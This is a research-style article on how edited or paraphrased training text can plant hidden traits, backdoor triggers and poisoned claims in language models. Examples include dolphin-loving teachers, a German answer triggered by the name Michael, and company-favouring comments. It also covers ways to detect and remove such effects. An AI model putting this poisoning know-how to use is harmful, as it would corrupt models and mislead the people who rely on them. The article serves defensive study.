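With three copies of each model and standard deviations of 2 points, the standard error of the difference is 1.6 points. A difference must reach about 4.5 points to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Three copies are therefore enough to confirm a collapse in accuracy but not to rule out a small loss.

A large drop in accuracy is easy to notice even without the clean training text. Anyone with a clean test set can score the model before and after training, and training on relevant questions shouldn't make it much worse. In the TextCloak study by Zhao and colleagues, Qwen3-8B answered 78.7% of the school science questions correctly before fine-tuning and 37.7% after training on the rewritten text. Less severe damage can go unnoticed because the model may still improve. On the competition mathematics problems, the same model rose from 20.7% to 34.5%,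 and only someone who had also trained it on the clean text would know that it should have reached 38.5%.

Other edits don't affect accuracy but change the model in a way that no standard test covers. The models trained on edited and clean text then look the same until someone tests for that change.

### Paraphrases from a model told to love dolphins

Gisler and colleagues produced a narrow change of this kind by fine-tuning student models on paraphrases from a teacher model prompted to love dolphins. That prompt was a system prompt, the standing instruction a model receives before any request. Each request then told the teacher to act as "a lens, not a filter".

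The fidelity check required the judge to give a paraphrase with even one trivial difference a score too low to pass. This table shows the percentage of answers that named the animal in question.

| Animal | Untrained model | Student of the neutral teacher | Student of the animal-loving teacher | Difference between students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | 32.0 | 34.0 | 53.1 | 19.1 |
| Eagle | 13.6 | 18.9 | 30.1 | 11.1 |
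| Owl | 12.9 | 13.4 | 16.9 | 3.6 |
| Elephant | 6.0 | 8.8 | 11.4 | 2.6 |
| Wolf | 2.9 | 3.4 | 5.5 | 2.1 |

The neutral teacher had no system prompt, so its students show the effect of training on this kind of text alone. Neutral paraphrases raised the share of eagles by 5.3 points. If Gisler and colleagues had compared the eagle-loving teacher's student only with the untrained model, they would have attributed 16.5 points to the instruction instead of 11.1.

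Both students learned from paraphrases, so the difference between them isolates the effect of the teacher's instruction. Gisler and colleagues didn't train a model on the original sentences, though a buyer of edited text would also want to know how the students compare with one.

The effect for dolphins is too large to dismiss. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 12.3 to 25.9 points, although this reflects only variation between questions, not between training runs, which the paper doesn't report. The results for elephants and wolves are much less certain. Both are statistically significant by the paper's test, but smaller than the 5.3-point shift that neutral paraphrases produced for eagles. In an earlier version of the experiment, with different paraphrasing instructions, dog-loving and fly-loving teachers had no detectable effect.

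As with dolphins, using insults didn't block the effect for eagles. When the eagle-loving teacher paraphrased insults to eagles, the difference was 12.8 points, slightly more than with unrelated sentences. The teachers did soften a few insults. For example, dolphins "competing violently" for mates became dolphins "passionately vying" for them. But when the researchers used a third model to recheck thousands of these paraphrases, they found only seven such cases for dolphins and two for eagles, at most 0.3% of those the first judge had accepted.

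The insults may have had no effect on the students' preferences, so the wording did not necessarily outweigh the meaning. Students of the neutral teacher were trained on the same insults and named dolphins and eagles about as often as the untrained model did. Gisler and colleagues suggest that paraphrasing is a mechanical task that hardly affects a model's preferences. A student trained to write its own attacks on dolphins might have behaved differently.

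The judges may also have missed a difference in tone. "Enjoy" appeared 8 times in the dolphin-loving teacher's paraphrases and once in the neutral teacher's. For eagles the counts were 9 and 0. "Harmony" was similarly lopsided. These counts are tiny for sets of 10,000 paraphrases, and a search through thousands of words will find a few such imbalances by chance. A warmer tone also wouldn't obviously lead one student to prefer dolphins and another eagles. Knowing how often the dolphin-loving teacher's student named eagles would help, but the tables give each student's rate only for its own teacher's animal.

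The study also tested only preferences for animals, in one small model. It had no systematic human check of fidelity, although the researchers read paraphrases on which the two judges disagreed.

Even with the right question, a few answers wouldn't have revealed the change. The untrained model already names dolphins a third of the time, so nobody would be surprised to hear "dolphin" from the student. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 34.0% and 53.1%, a tester needs about 100 answers from each model. For wolves, the tester needs about 1,500. (Both figures assume independent answers to a single question.)

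### How wording could carry a preference

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for how a student picks up a trait from text that never mentions it. As a model reads, each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A system prompt about loving cats changes the teacher's activations, and Blank and colleagues found that most of the change that matters is a shift in one direction. Training on the teacher's output then shifts the student's activations in nearly the same direction.

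They measured both shifts by averaging over many requests *x*:

$$v_{\text{teacher}}=\operatorname{mean}_x\big[h(\text{trait prompt},x)-h(\text{neutral prompt},x)\big]$$

$$v_{\text{student}}=\operatorname{mean}_x\big[h_{\text{trained}}(x)-h_{\text{untrained}}(x)\big]$$

Here *h* stands for the activations, and the student receives the neutral prompt before and after training. The cosine similarity between the two shifts rose steadily during training. It stayed near 0.1 for a student trained on an unbiased teacher's output.

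Suppose the instruction to love cats also makes the teacher slightly more likely to write "quickly" than "rapidly". A filter for mentions of cats leaves that word choice in the text, along with thousands like it. Training makes the student more likely to make all these choices. Shifting the student's activations in the teacher's direction achieves this, but also makes the student more likely to mention cats.

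Blank and colleagues tested whether the shift causes the behaviour. Adding the student's shift to an untrained model's activations made that model name the animal much more often, and removing it from the trained student eliminated more than half of the effect. When they removed the teacher's shift while the teacher was writing, the student learned almost none of the preference. Most of these experiments used lists of numbers, but the researchers repeated them with paraphrases, using Llama-3.1-8B and a preference for tigers, and again found one direction that accounted for much of the effect.

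This account also suggests why some animals transfer and others don't. For each of 16 animals, Blank and colleagues added the teacher's shift directly to an untrained model and compared its behavior with a trained student's. For one of their models, the correlation between the two was 0.75. Raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs did not transfer by either method. A tester who suspects a particular trait could try the direct shift first, since it requires no training.

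The same direction usually doesn't work in another model. Adding a model's own shift helped it predict text from a biased copy of itself, but helped much less with text from a different model and sometimes made its predictions worse. A paired test on one model family can therefore miss an effect that appears in another.

Student models picked up the preferences in low-rank training, which adjusts a model through a small set of added parameters, but not when the researchers updated all of the model's parameters. Blank and colleagues also say that the single direction doesn't account for the whole effect.

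### Testing with the rest of the training data

A model trained on the perturbed text alone can show no effect, even though a tester might expect the effect to be strongest there. In one experiment in *Homeopathic Learning*, a copy of Qwen3-8B instructed to answer in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A fresh copy trained only on these lists never answered in German, whether or not a question mentioned Michael.

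The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. After training on this mixture, the student answered in German 72% of the time when a question mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. The extra training steps don't explain the result, because training for just as long on the 5,000 lists alone still produced no German.

This is likely because the name and the task always occur together in the poisoned lists, so the lists don't show which of them goes with the hidden trait. The model seems to learn to associate the trait mainly with the task, and that association has little effect when someone asks for a short story. Clean lists include the same task without the trait, which leaves the name as the better explanation.

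These lists aren't edits of a clean text, but the result affects how to run a paired test on any text. One model should train on the clean text and the other on the perturbed text, each combined with everything else the real training set will contain. This other material matters because, with a fixed total of 30,000 lists, the German answers peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the lists were poisoned and fell to zero when all of them were. The questions also need to include possible triggers, since a test with a thousand questions that never mentioned Michael would have found nothing.

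### Finding the question to ask

Gisler and colleagues knew to ask about animals. A tester without that knowledge could compare the two models on a long list of traits, but the list might omit the trait that matters. With 1,000 traits and a 5% significance level, about 50 would also appear to differ by chance, and two or three of those would appear to differ again when tested on a newly trained pair.

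Another approach is to work backwards from the text. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* presents a method called SALVE, which looks for the instruction that would make an untrained model most likely to write the text in question. For requests $x_i$ and answers $y_i$, it tries to find the system prompt *s* that minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}-\log p(y_i\mid x_i,s)$$

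This is the ordinary training loss, except that the model's parameters stay fixed and the instruction changes. If the answers came from the same model under a hidden instruction, no other instruction should fit them better on average.

Searching every possible sentence is impractical, so SALVE starts with a sequence of adjustable embeddings in place of a written prompt. It tunes the embeddings to lower the loss, then asks the model to put them into words. It builds a prompt sentence by sentence from many of these attempts, keeping the versions with the lowest loss.

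SALVE recovered 20 prompts in tests on lists of numbers from teacher models that favored an animal, and 18 of them named the right animal. One began by describing an assistant with "a profound love for cats". Seven methods that didn't have the model put the tuned embeddings into words never named the animal.

SALVE also recovered the animal from lists that hardly changed the students trained on them. A recovered instruction is therefore evidence of how somebody produced the text, but the tester still has to question a pair of trained models to learn whether the text affected them. The method has worked on number lists and selected preference data, but the study doesn't cover faithful paraphrases. These may be harder because the theory assumes unfiltered text, and Gisler and colleagues filtered their paraphrases heavily. Recovered prompts can also include invented details, such as a warning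 about carbohydrates in a prompt recovered from data chosen to encourage flattery.

A tester can also examine the trained model's activations. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran the same unrelated web text through models before and after fine-tuning and subtracted one set of activations from the other. They translated the average difference over the first few tokens into words, and also added a stronger version of it to the trained model's activations to see what the model would write. For a model trained to love cats through lists of numbers, the words included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", and the model's response to a request for a joke about a barista included a "cozy cat coffee".

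Minder and colleagues gave these activation results to a language model and asked it what the training had been about. After sending the models five prompts, it identified at least the broad topic for 91% of 33 fine-tuned models. Without the activation results, it did so for only 39%, even with fifty prompts.

Most of those 33 models had trained on a single narrow subject. When Minder and colleagues mixed in an equal amount of ordinary web text, the language model could no longer reliably identify the topic. Clean data can therefore hide the trace of a narrow change, and in *Homeopathic Learning* it could strengthen the change itself. However, the web text was unrelated to the narrow subject, while the backdoors in *Homeopathic Learning* grew strongest with clean examples of the same task.

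### Rephrasing the text before training

A company that can't identify the edits might have a language model rephrase everything before training, as some developers already do with web pages to improve their quality. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, tested whether this removes poison. They replaced reader comments on web pages with poisoned text, then had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia. This table shows how much poison remained.

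| Poison | What had to survive | Share of documents |
|---|---|---|
| Claim that one company is better than its rival | The claim | 65.3% |
| Claim that one company is better than its rival | The claim, still as a question and answer | 34.3% |
| Harmful answer after a trigger | The content of the answer | 70.0% |
| Harmful answer after a trigger | The trigger | 6.7% |
| Random characters after a trigger | The trigger and the characters | 1.2% |
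| Question repeated word for word after a trigger | The exact repetition | 1.0% |

A claim survives paraphrasing better than a format does because a paraphrase has to keep the meaning of the text, so a model told to paraphrase should keep the claim about the two companies. It is likely to turn the question-and-answer layout into ordinary prose, because the layout isn't part of that claim and encyclopedias rarely use it. Random characters and exact repetitions have even less meaning to preserve. A third of the claims also disappeared, perhaps because a reader's comment looked out of place on the page.

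Rephrasing is therefore a poor defence against edits that add or change facts. If an editor inserts "which opened in 1998" into a sentence about a clinic, a good paraphrase will keep the date. Rephrasing may well remove a substituted word, such as "increase" in place of "raise", or a trigger made of a rare word or a fixed phrase. Removing the trigger doesn't make the text safe, though, since 70% of the harmful answers remained.

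Even if a claim survives rephrasing, it may not affect a model trained on the text. Graf and colleagues didn't train on the rephrased pages, but they trained small models from scratch on favourable claims in several formats. In the largest, a 1.3-billion-parameter model, claims labelled "Q" and "A" raised the preference for the favoured company by 19.3 percentage points, and claims without labels raised it by 18.2. After further training on clean conversations, the effects were 2.2 and −0.3 points. A claim that loses its labels can evidently still influence a model in pretraining, though later training may remove most of the influence.

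Rephrasing should work better on Gisler and colleagues' paraphrases, since their effect seems to come from the wording. It would make sense to rephrase with a model from a different family than the one that will train on the text, because a model from the same family could add traces of its own, much as the neutral paraphrases did with eagles. However, *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports that some poisoned data kept its effect through both filtering and paraphrasing.

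The tester can train a second pair of models to check whether the remedy worked. The tester rephrases both the clean and the perturbed text with the same model, trains a copy on each, and compares the new difference with the original one. If the perturbed text raised a preference by 19 points before rephrasing and by 4 points afterwards (invented figures), rephrasing removed about four fifths of the effect. The tester should also check the accuracy of the model trained on the rephrased clean text, since the difference can also shrink if rephrasing makes both texts worse training data.
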